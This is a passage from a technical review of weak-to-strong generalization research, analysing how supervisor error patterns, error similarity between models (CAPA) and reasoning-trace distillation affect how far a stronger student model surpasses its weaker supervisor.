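| 100% | 25% | 75% | 67% |

In the second row, the labels on hard examples are barely better than chance, but the student can still correct them with enough data. In the third, they are slightly worse than chance, and the student ends up performing worse than its supervisor. Small datasets are safer in the last two rows, because the student still relies partly on what it learned before this training.

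The OpenAI team tested this on language tasks with artificial labels. Each set was as accurate as a real supervisor's labels, but the errors were in different places, such as on random questions or on the longest ones. The students' results varied widely. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. They learned errors on the longest questions much faster than a real supervisor's errors, because that pattern is easy to learn.

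In the SciQ experiment with a perfectly imitable supervisor, the team also added random errors to the supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the extra errors, because the random errors averaged out while the systematic ones remained.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a linear image network that supervises a nonlinear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects many of the supervisor's labels early in training, but too much training can then make the student worse.

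Natural examples of systematic errors appear when the supervisor labels data unlike those it trained on. Jeon and colleagues tested AlexNet supervisors on animal photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). These are the results for naive finetuning, with PGR worked out from average scores:

| Dataset | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Raw gain | PGR |
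|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 11.9 | 0.61 |
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 | −0.5 | −0.01 |

Camelyon17 is the clearest case because it has only two labels, tumour and no tumour. The student finished within a point of its supervisor and 30 points below its ceiling. If the supervisor's errors had been random, training on its 66.9% accurate labels would have needed about nine times as much data as training on correct ones, but a student with enough images would have approached the ceiling. The supervisor on Camelyon17 was 12 points more accurate than the one on ImageNet, so a supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how much of the gap a student will recover. The distance to the ceiling is wider on all three shifted datasets, which may account for part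 of the difference.

On deliberately corrupted versions of ImageNet, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

Within a single dataset, more accurate supervisors tended to produce more accurate students. Jeon and colleagues' weighting method usually gave the most weight to the best of three supervisors. It raised average accuracy on the three shifted datasets from 47% to about 52%, still far below the average ceiling.

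### Examples that contain two patterns

The table of easy and hard examples rests on the assumption that nothing carries over between the two kinds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) attributes weak-to-strong gains to such carryover.

They divide the clues in the data into easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can. Suppose a weak supervisor recognises zebras by their stripes, and the student can also learn their body shape. In an ordinary photograph both are visible, so the supervisor uses the stripes to label it correctly, and the student learns from the label that the shape also indicates a zebra. In a silhouette at dusk only the shape is visible, so the supervisor has to guess, but the student can now answer correctly.

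Shin and colleagues call the ordinary photographs overlap examples. Photographs that show only the stripes are easy-only examples; their labels are correct, but the student can't learn about shape from them. The silhouettes are hard-only examples, and their labels are too unreliable to learn from. The number of overlap examples therefore limits the student much more than the size of the whole dataset does.

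Their theorem bounds the student's error on hard-only examples. Let ε be the share of these that the supervisor mislabels, d the share on which the student departs from the supervisor's label, and q the share on which it replaces a wrong label with the right answer. The student can spoil at most d − q correct labels, so

student's error ≤ ε − q + (d − q) = ε + d − 2q

The overlap examples guarantee that q is at least c · ε · (1 − e) for a student that answers similar examples in the same way. The term e is the share of correctly labelled overlap examples on which the student disagrees with the label, and c measures how far knowledge spreads from overlap examples to mislabelled hard ones. With ε = 0.4, c = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the student corrects at least 18% of the hard-only examples. If it disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of these examples, its error is at most 24%, compared with the supervisor's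 40%. The theorem assumes that knowledge spreads and doesn't determine how large c is on real data.

Shin and colleagues first tested the account on artificial data, where they knew which examples contained which patterns. Each example had 20 easy features and 20 hard ones, and the supervisor received zeros in place of the hard ones. They used 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap examples five at a time. The student's accuracy rose most on hard-only test examples. On easy-only ones, it started below the supervisor's and slowly caught up. Adding easy-only examples instead didn't improve accuracy on hard-only ones. Adding hard-only examples didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy.

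They then used 19 language datasets and the same pair of models as EleutherAI. Nobody labels real examples by pattern, so the types have to be estimated. The method treats examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, it counts those that resemble hard-only examples in a model's internal activations as overlap. The estimated shares vary a lot:

| Dataset | Task | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap |
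|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | Sentiment of reviews | 15% | 8% | 77% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| Anthropic HH | Preferences between responses | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| PAWS | Recognising paraphrases | 36% | 51% | 13% |

For each dataset, the researchers trained students on equal-sized sets containing 0 to 100% overlap examples. Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples. Some students did worse than their supervisors when that share was low, and some came close to the ceiling when it was high. The same pattern appeared in many of the nine datasets that used hand-written labelling rules as the supervisor and a small neural network as the student.

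The evidence from real data is weaker than it looks, because overlap examples are by construction ones the supervisor is confident about. On the Anthropic preference data, the supervisor has low confidence in about 90% of the examples outside the overlap group, so replacing them with overlap examples also removes many wrong labels. Cleaner labels alone might have produced much of the improvement. Only the artificial data clearly separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of overlap, and adding correctly labelled easy-only examples to those data did not help.

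If the account is right, the capability gap has two opposing effects. A weaker supervisor has learned fewer patterns, which leaves more for the student to learn. But fewer examples then contain a pattern the supervisor has learned, so the student has fewer reliable labels from which to learn the rest. Gains should be largest at an intermediate gap, whose size depends on how often easy and hard patterns occur together in the data. This could explain why the same gap hurts the student on one task but not on another. Liu and Alahi's falling PGR would then mean that AlexNet's supply of reliable labels shrank faster than the room for improvement grew.

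### Correct labels on easy examples

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether easy examples alone are enough when the labels contain no errors. They trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The design has no weak supervisor and instead represents a person who labels only what they understand.

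Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, resembles PGR but uses the untrained model as its baseline. It is 0 if easy examples help no more than having no examples, and 1 if they help as much as hard ones. These are the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which saw eight or ten examples in its prompt:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
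|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (science and maths) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Only the ARC figure is precise, and the interval for StrategyQA includes zero. Still, the estimates are consistently high, and on MMLU they stay near 1 for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

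Ten examples can't teach college physics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. On GSM8K as a whole, the same model scored 4.8% without examples and 56.2% with eight worked solutions. Some of that gain comes from learning how to lay out an answer. To test whether format explained all of the improvement, Hase and colleagues used trivial questions in the same format, which generally helped less than the best real examples.

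Recovery fell when the training questions became much easier. For college science and maths, it was 74% with eighth-grade questions and 57% with third-grade ones. A weaker supervisor would presumably limit training to easier questions in a similar way, so the drop roughly indicates how much a wider gap reduces recovery when all the labels are correct.

Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones have more label errors. Hase and colleagues made the error rate on hard MMLU questions twice that on easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on the easy questions did better on the hard test than models trained on the hard questions.

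Jeon and colleagues later found something similar with weak labels on their three shifted image datasets. Students trained only on images where all the supervisors agreed averaged 50.1%, compared with 49.8% for students trained on every image. The difference is tiny, but including the disputed images, which had the least reliable labels, did not raise the average.

Training on easy examples isn't always enough, even when the labels are correct. On many of OpenAI's language tasks, accuracy rose when the training set included harder questions, and on chess, training on easy puzzles didn't improve models' performance on the hardest ones. The pretraining data for the models Hase and colleagues tested probably included college science, whereas the data for OpenAI's models often didn't include the strongest chess moves.

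## Similar and different errors in twelve model pairs

Shin and colleagues attribute weak-to-strong gains to patterns that the student can learn and the supervisor can't. If they are right, the gain should depend on how much the two models' errors differ, as well as on the gap between their scores. Two models that each get 70% of questions right may fail on the same 30%, or on mostly different ones. In the second case they have complementary knowledge, because each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested whether such differences predict the gain across 12 model pairs.

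### Measuring how alike two models' errors are

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree a lot whatever their errors look like. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Two unrelated models at 50% agree on only half. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this chance agreement. The study's own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), makes the same correction and also takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is:

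CAPA = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Here O is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer option and add up the products, then average over all questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. E is the agreement to expect from unrelated models that are equally accurate:

E = q₁ · q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (k − 1)

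where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer and k is the number of options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models are no more alike than unrelated ones, and a value near 1 means that they make nearly all the same mistakes.

Suppose two models answer two questions with options A and B, and the right answers are A and then B. The first model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the second model gives it 0.7 and then 0.6. Observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, so the average, O, is 0.61. Both models give the correct answers an average probability of 0.55, so E is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105 / 0.495, or 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, its maximum, because it ignores confidence and both models favoured A on both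 questions.

### Similarity and gain

The four supervisors were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion, Phi-2, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The three students had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma series. The researchers ran every pair on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study, for a total of 180 training runs, all with the confidence loss. Before each run, they fitted a small classifier to the student to measure how well it could already do the task. They calculated CAPA between this starting student and the finetuned supervisor, then trained the student on weak labels and measured its gain over its starting accuracy.

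Gains were larger where the two models were less alike; the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and starting student weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant (p < 0.01).

Squaring the correlations shows that similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variation in gain, but only 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. If the accuracy gap correlates equally strongly with similarity and with gain, both correlations must be about 0.88 to be consistent with the two published figures. In that case, the accuracy gap alone would have predicted the gain slightly better than CAPA did.

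Much of this probably reflects the student catching up with its supervisor. The accuracy gap here is the supervisor's lead over the student before the student's training, and it averaged 4.1 points. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would gain exactly that lead without any weak-to-strong effect. A large lead also lowers CAPA, despite the correction for chance. If one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 60%, they can agree on at most 80%, which caps the similarity of their chosen answers at 0.55.

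With the accuracy gap held fixed, the student's gain over its own starting accuracy and its raw gain over the supervisor differ by a constant, so the remaining partial correlation of −0.35 is the same for both. This modest correlation means that, among cases with the same accuracy gap, students tended to beat their supervisors by more when the two models' errors differed.

The p-value may also make the result look more certain than it is. CAPA varied mostly between tasks and hardly at all between model pairs on the same task, so the 180 runs are more like 15 independent data points. With 15 points, a partial correlation of −0.35 would occur by chance about one time in five. The result is also more useful for guessing which tasks will show large gains than for choosing a supervisor for a given task.

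The researchers left out three more supervisors: SmolLM (1.7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). On some tasks these were less accurate than the students were before training, and training on their labels made the students worse. Leaving them out removed most of the widest gaps and some of the failures. A very weak supervisor can make quite different mistakes from its student and still improve it very little, so including these runs would probably have weakened the correlation. In the remaining pairs, the student has two to six times as many parameters as its supervisor, which by EleutherAI's rule is at most about 1.6 orders of magnitude in compute, compared with seven in the OpenAI study.

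The correlation also does not show that different errors cause larger gains. Testing that would require making a model err differently without making it less capable, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

### A higher ceiling

The usual strong ceiling treats a student's performance after training on correct labels as the best it can achieve. The true limit is higher if the supervisor has knowledge that the student wouldn't learn even from correct labels. The researchers therefore proposed a new ceiling, which counts a question as answerable if either the supervisor or the strong ceiling model gets it right.

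| | Average accuracy | Lead over the starting student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student after weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Usual strong ceiling | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Ceiling with the supervisor's knowledge added | 89.2% | 14.1 |

The student's raw gain of 3.3 points gave a PGR of 0.46 under the usual ceiling. The new ceiling widens the gap to 10.0 points, so the same gain gives a PGR of 0.33.

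The new ceiling overstates what a student could learn, though, because reaching it would require knowing which model to believe on every question where they disagree. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. On a yes-or-no task, a supervisor that guessed at random would be right on half of the ceiling model's mistakes. That would raise the new ceiling to about 93%, higher than the average with the real supervisors, even though a student could learn nothing from the guesses. The 0.33 is therefore better read as a lower bound on how much of the useful knowledge the students recovered.

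### Where the students' correct answers came from

The researchers divided the test questions into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each got them right, to separate the two sources of knowledge. The ceiling model here was a copy of the student finetuned on the same correctly labelled half of the data as the supervisor. The shares below follow from the average accuracies in the previous table.

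| Test questions | Share of all questions | Accuracy of the student after weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Only the ceiling model right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor right | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Both models wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

In the second row the supervisor was wrong, so a correct answer had to come from the student's own knowledge. Burns and colleagues favoured this explanation, called elicitation, in which weak labels draw out knowledge that a strong model already has. In the third row the student's own knowledge would not have been enough even with correct labels, so the researchers credit its correct answers to the supervisor.

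Elicitation contributed much more to the student's score than the supervisor's complementary knowledge did. Multiplying each group's share of the questions by the student's accuracy on them gives about 7 points for elicitation and about 1 for complementary knowledge, where the 42.2% accuracy applies to fewer than 3 questions in 100. These figures are rough, since the four products add up to 84% and the student actually scored 82.5%, presumably because group sizes vary between tasks. That discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

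Some of the 42.2% is also due to chance. The researchers found that finetuning on a different random half of the data changes roughly 10% of a model's predictions, and on a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer makes it right. They use this to explain the 12.2% in the last row. Chance may account for more than that in the third row, because the models are probably less certain on questions where they disagree, so another finetuning run would change those answers more easily. A fairer baseline would be a second copy of the ceiling model, trained on other correct labels and scored on the same questions.

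Across the 12 pairs, students that took more right answers from their supervisors also took more wrong ones. Averaged over the four supervisors, the Gemma student was right on 47% of the questions that only the supervisor had right and on 70% of those that only the ceiling model had right. For Llama the figures were 41% and 72%, and for Qwen 38% and 74%. None of the three was better than the others at telling which labels to trust, the skill that the higher ceiling depends on.

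On the questions they had trained on, by contrast, the students were right on 59% of those that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right. They had learned a good part of what the supervisor could add, but on new questions they relied on their own abilities. This probably helped them overall, since the supervisor is wrong far more often than it alone is right.

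### Predicting the result before training

CAPA can be computed before weak-to-strong training begins, but it requires correct answers to a sample of questions, because chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are. People who supervise a superhuman model might not have those answers. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman developed a predictor that needs no labels in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). It compares the two models' internal representations, which are the lists of numbers they turn each example into.

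In their theory, finetuning fits a linear function to a fixed representation. Some patterns of answers across a dataset are easy to produce in this way and others are out of reach. Let y be the pattern of correct answers for n examples, P_w the operation that keeps the part of a pattern the supervisor's representation can produce, and P_s the same operation for the student. The supervisor misses whatever is left of y after applying P_w. The student inherits only the part of this error that it can produce itself, so

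shortfall ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

where I leaves a pattern unchanged, and the shortfall is the average squared difference between the predictions of the weakly trained student and those of its ceiling.

A student can fit wrong labels closely and still improve on them. In one illustration, the student's representation contains the correct answer, and the supervisor's contains it mixed with noise. If the correct answer makes up 60% of the mixture's variance, the supervisor's squared error is 0.4. The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly by using thousands of irrelevant features to memorise the noise. Those features differ on every new example, so the memorised noise has almost no effect there, and the student's squared error falls to 0.4², or 0.16.

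Because y is unknown in practice, the predictor replaces it with the worst case, the largest shortfall that any labels of the same overall size could produce. Xue and colleagues tested this with one student and many supervisors in three settings:

- 150 small transformers supervising a larger one on predicting the properties of molecules
- 22 text-embedding models supervising a stronger one on moral judgments
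- 28 language models supervising Qwen-7B on SciQ, Amazon reviews and CosmosQA

In all three cases, the predictor's ranking of the supervisors closely matched their ranking by the student's final error. The predictor also worked where supervisor size was an unreliable guide. Among the smaller language models, a supervisor's size was only weakly related to how well its student did, and some small molecular models that had trained for longer made better supervisors than larger ones.

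This is compatible with the CAPA result, though the two seem to conflict. Two models with identical representations have a predicted shortfall of zero, the best possible, whereas CAPA would suggest that such a pair has little to gain. Both are right because the student reaches its ceiling, but that ceiling is no higher than the supervisor's own score. A supervisor unlike its student leaves more room for improvement and, usually, a larger shortfall. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise derives a gain that grows as the models become less similar, in a setting where misleading features affect the labels. The shortfall is the better guide for choosing a supervisor for a given student, because the final score is what matters in that choice.

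Whether a predictor without labels can be relied on is another matter. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't settle in general whether a student will beat its supervisor. In their example, each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The table gives average squared errors for two possible truths:

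| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the trained student are identical in both rows, yet weak-to-strong training does harm in the first and helps in the second. Comparing the models' predictions or representations therefore cannot reveal which row applies. Xue and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the supervisor learned from correct labels through a representation that they can inspect. This assumption is reasonable in an experiment with two language models, but much harder to justify for a human supervisor, whose representation nobody can inspect.

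However, a few correct labels can help a lot when several supervisors are available. Li and Cai show that the expected loss from weighting the supervisors badly shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of correct labels and d is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, d is at most 4, no matter how large the student's representation is. Finding out which supervisors suit a student therefore doesn't take more correct labels just because the student is more capable.

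The labels should be used to measure the errors the student would inherit, because a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor substitute. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. These results are for linear students and artificial data. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors differ this much, but there is at least a hint from the CAPA experiments that accuracy does not capture everything that makes a supervisor useful to a student.

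### Are capable models' errors converging?

If different errors help, it matters whether models are becoming more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 open models from 2024 and earlier on two collections of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both collections and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

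The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that stage. Similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, so the rise did not come mainly from hard questions. Greater confidence can raise CAPA by itself, because even two identical copies of a model would score 0 if the model gave each of two answers a 50% probability. But a version of the measure that uses only the models' chosen answers also rose.

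Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same using a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Their regression for the four-option questions implies a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

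Part of the convergence may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure and CAPA treat all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right and so more likely to be chosen by a capable model. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. As models improve, a growing share of their supposed errors would be on questions that they all answer correctly but the key has wrong.

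CAPA values are also hard to compare across levels of accuracy. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each yes-or-no answer as depending on whether a hidden score clears a threshold. If two models' hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a CAPA of 0.33 when both models are 50% accurate and 0.20 when both are 95% accurate. CAPA may therefore exaggerate convergence as weak models approach 50% accuracy and understate it among very accurate ones.

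Newer evidence is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations may not show that models converge outside multiple-choice tests, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters whose probabilities varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have an error correlation of about 0.86 if half of the events happened. In contrast, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on trick questions about everyday situations and found that the weaker open-weight models failed most alike, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual failures. But it reports how often two models fail together, which is higher for models that fail often, even if their errors are unrelated.

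Models of similar ability seem to make more similar errors as they become more capable, at least on multiple-choice questions, though the size of this trend is uncertain. The researchers who measured CAPA warn that it could reduce the gains from training models on one another's labels. The warning applies most directly to bootstrapping, where each supervisor is only slightly weaker than its student and both are highly capable. It applies less clearly to wide gaps, because the 130-model comparison looked only at models with similar accuracy. The errors of a weak supervisor and a much stronger student could remain as different as ever while those of strong models converge. The trend also doesn't describe human supervisors, whose mistakes may differ from a model's in ways that comparing models wouldn't reveal.

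Convergence would also make adding supervisors less useful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 or so items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A student trained on the panel's labels would get no correct label for those 51 items. Filtering for agreement between supervisors would keep the mistake wherever the judges also chose the same wrong answer.

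## Reasoning traces: when the supervisor writes solutions instead of labels

When every supervisor gives the same wrong label, the student has nothing to learn from. A worked solution, or reasoning trace, can still be useful when its answer is wrong, because most of its steps may be sound. A student trained on traces learns to imitate the steps as well as the answer.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a student solving a problem that its supervisor got wrong. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten nested subsets of {1, …, 10}. The supervisor found the right formula, the sum of (n + 1)¹⁰ for n from 1 to 10, but it took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 and so answered 0 instead of 5. Before training, the student wrote a short program for a wrong formula and answered 9. After training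 on the supervisor's traces, it worked step by step, used 984 tokens instead of 307, and answered 5.

The student had learned to lay out a long solution, but it got the right answer by luck. It summed n¹⁰, a wrong formula that happens to give the same last digit as the correct one. The paper instead credits the student with keeping the supervisor's method and fixing the arithmetic. The studies below mostly grade final answers, so they would count this solution as a success.

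### Supervisors from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

That paper's method is called W2SR, for weak-to-strong reasoning. The supervisors are Qwen2.5 models already trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with known answers and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Each supervisor writes one solution to every training problem, and the problems come from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. The method then finetunes the students on these solutions. The students are a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths and general models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

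Yuan and colleagues report a "reasoning gap recovered", which is PGR except that the ceiling is the same student after its own reinforcement learning, not after training on correct labels. The scores below are averages over four maths benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and PGR is calculated from those averages. "Correct only" means the student was trained only on traces with the right final answer, which requires an answer key.

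| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Untrained student | Student, all traces | Student, correct only | Student after RL | PGR, all | PGR, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7B (maths) | 21.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1.5B | 7B (maths) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 1.5B | 14B | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 54.7 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
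| 7B | 14B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 54.7 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| 1.5B | 32B | 30.9 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 7B | 32B | 50.5 | 38.9 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 14B | 32B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 0.83 | 1.05 |

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* claims that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from a single pair on a single benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student on MATH, using only correct traces. With all traces, the figure is 58%.

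For a fixed student, a stronger supervisor always gave better results, so a wider gap hurt. Results were worst with the smallest supervisor, whose unfiltered traces lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's MATH score from 60.2% to 52.0% and also lowered two of its other maths scores. The student's average score still rose slightly, mainly because its GPQA score rose from 14% to 29%. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give 25%, so before training, the student probably often failed to give a usable answer, and even a poor supervisor could teach it to give one.

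Yuan and colleagues conclude that returns diminish as the supervisor grows, but their averages show returns diminishing with the supervisor's size and not with its ability. With all traces, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor with the 7-billion one raised the 32-billion-parameter student's average by 11.0 points, and moving to 14 billion added only 2.3. The supervisor's own score rose by 19.6 points in the first step and 4.2 in the second, so the student gained about 0.55 points per point of supervisor improvement both times. On MATH, the paper's own example, moving from a 7-billion to a 32-billion-parameter supervisor added just 0.4 points, but by then the student was within a point of its score after reinforcement learning and had little room to improve.

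Increasing the student's size while keeping the same supervisor made less difference. Under the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR was almost the same for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students, though the larger student's raw gain was about 3 to 4 points higher. The 7-billion-parameter student did better than its size suggests, presumably because it specialises in maths. Under the 7-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR rose with student size, but the smaller student's ceiling was only 4.2 points above the supervisor's score, so this comparison is shaky.

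These figures are not directly comparable with those from the labelling experiments. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter supervisors were already much better than their untrained students, so much of the apparent improvement is the student catching up with its supervisor. The supervisors had probably also been trained on the problems they then solved for the students, since their reinforcement learning used MATH training data. Burns and colleagues split their datasets to prevent this overlap.

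### Reasoning ability matters more than size

To separate size from reasoning ability, Yuan and colleagues compared their supervisors with the same Qwen models before reinforcement learning, which they call "non-reasoners". Increasing the non-reasoners' size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve the 7-billion-parameter student. In most cases, the smallest reinforcement-trained model in this comparison, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a better supervisor than the 32-billion-parameter non-reasoner.

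On MATH, the student scored 71.2% when supervised by the small reasoner and 67.2% when supervised by the 32-billion-parameter non-reasoner, though the supervisors themselves scored about the same (59.0% and 60.4%). On AMC 2023, a maths competition, the small reasoner was the better supervisor even though it scored 27.5% and the larger model scored 42.5%. That difference is six questions out of only 40, but the pattern held on all four benchmarks compared.

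A likely reason is that a non-reasoner's solutions look much like what the student would write anyway. The reasoner's solutions show a different way of working that a larger student can carry out with fewer mistakes. This would fit the idea that weak supervision mostly draws out abilities the student already has.

As expected, wrong solutions also helped. When the 7-billion-parameter student trained only on traces that ended in a wrong answer, its average score rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 45.6% for all traces and 50.8% for correct ones. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students also improved a great deal when trained only on wrong traces. Filtering out wrong answers still helped, most of all when the supervisor was weakest. It added 9.9 points with the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor but only 1.1 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

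Results are less consistent across model families. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) trained many students on traces from many supervisors and found that neither a supervisor's size nor its reasoning score reliably predicted how much the student improved. Models with 235 and 671 billion parameters were often worse supervisors than one with 32 billion. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model could also be a poor supervisor for a 14-billion-parameter student.

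### Passing on a difference between two models

A student that imitates a weaker model's solutions may also pick up its limitations. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the supervisor scores them token by token, which ordinarily pulls the student towards the supervisor's whole distribution. Two methods from 2026 build on this approach but try to avoid passing on the supervisor's limitations by transferring only the difference between two weak models. Lu and Liu instead used distillation during pretraining.

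Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, replace the supervisor with an artificial one, built from the student's starting model and two weaker models. For each possible next token, its probability is proportional to

p_student · (p_better / p_worse)^α

where p_student comes from a frozen copy of the student, p_better and p_worse come from the better and worse of the weak models, and α sets how strongly their difference counts. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. The worse weak model gives them 50% each, and the better one 30% and 70%. With α = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.56, so the target probabilities are 39% and 61%. Where the weak models agree, the target is just what the student would have done.

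The student was always Qwen3-8B, which began at 17.0% on four maths competitions. In the main experiment, the weak models were Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. W2S-OPD raised the student's score to 51.8%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation. But Qwen3-4B scored 48.8% after reinforcement learning, 32 points above the student's starting score, so it was weaker only in size. The trained student beat it by 3.0 points on maths and finished slightly below it on code.

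A second experiment used two models that were actually weaker than the student, neither with extra training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% and a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 1.7%. With these two, the student improved from 17.0% to 23.0%. It reached only 21.7% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model replaced the smaller one. Yu and colleagues conclude that a wider gap between the two weak models gives a more informative signal. That may be right, but a wider gap also tends to produce larger probability ratios, which has much the same effect as raising α. They never varied the gap between supervisor and student, only the gap between the two supervisors, and they report no PGR.

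### Students that start ahead of their supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did vary the student. Its method, Direct-OPD, gives the student a reward of log(p_after / p_before) for each token, where p_after and p_before are the probabilities a small model assigns to that token after and before reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting behaviour. In theory, the student ends up at a target of the same form as Yu and colleagues' formula, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller α.

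The small model had 1.5 billion parameters and improved from 26.3% to 44.4% through reinforcement learning, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Two of its three students were already better than that:

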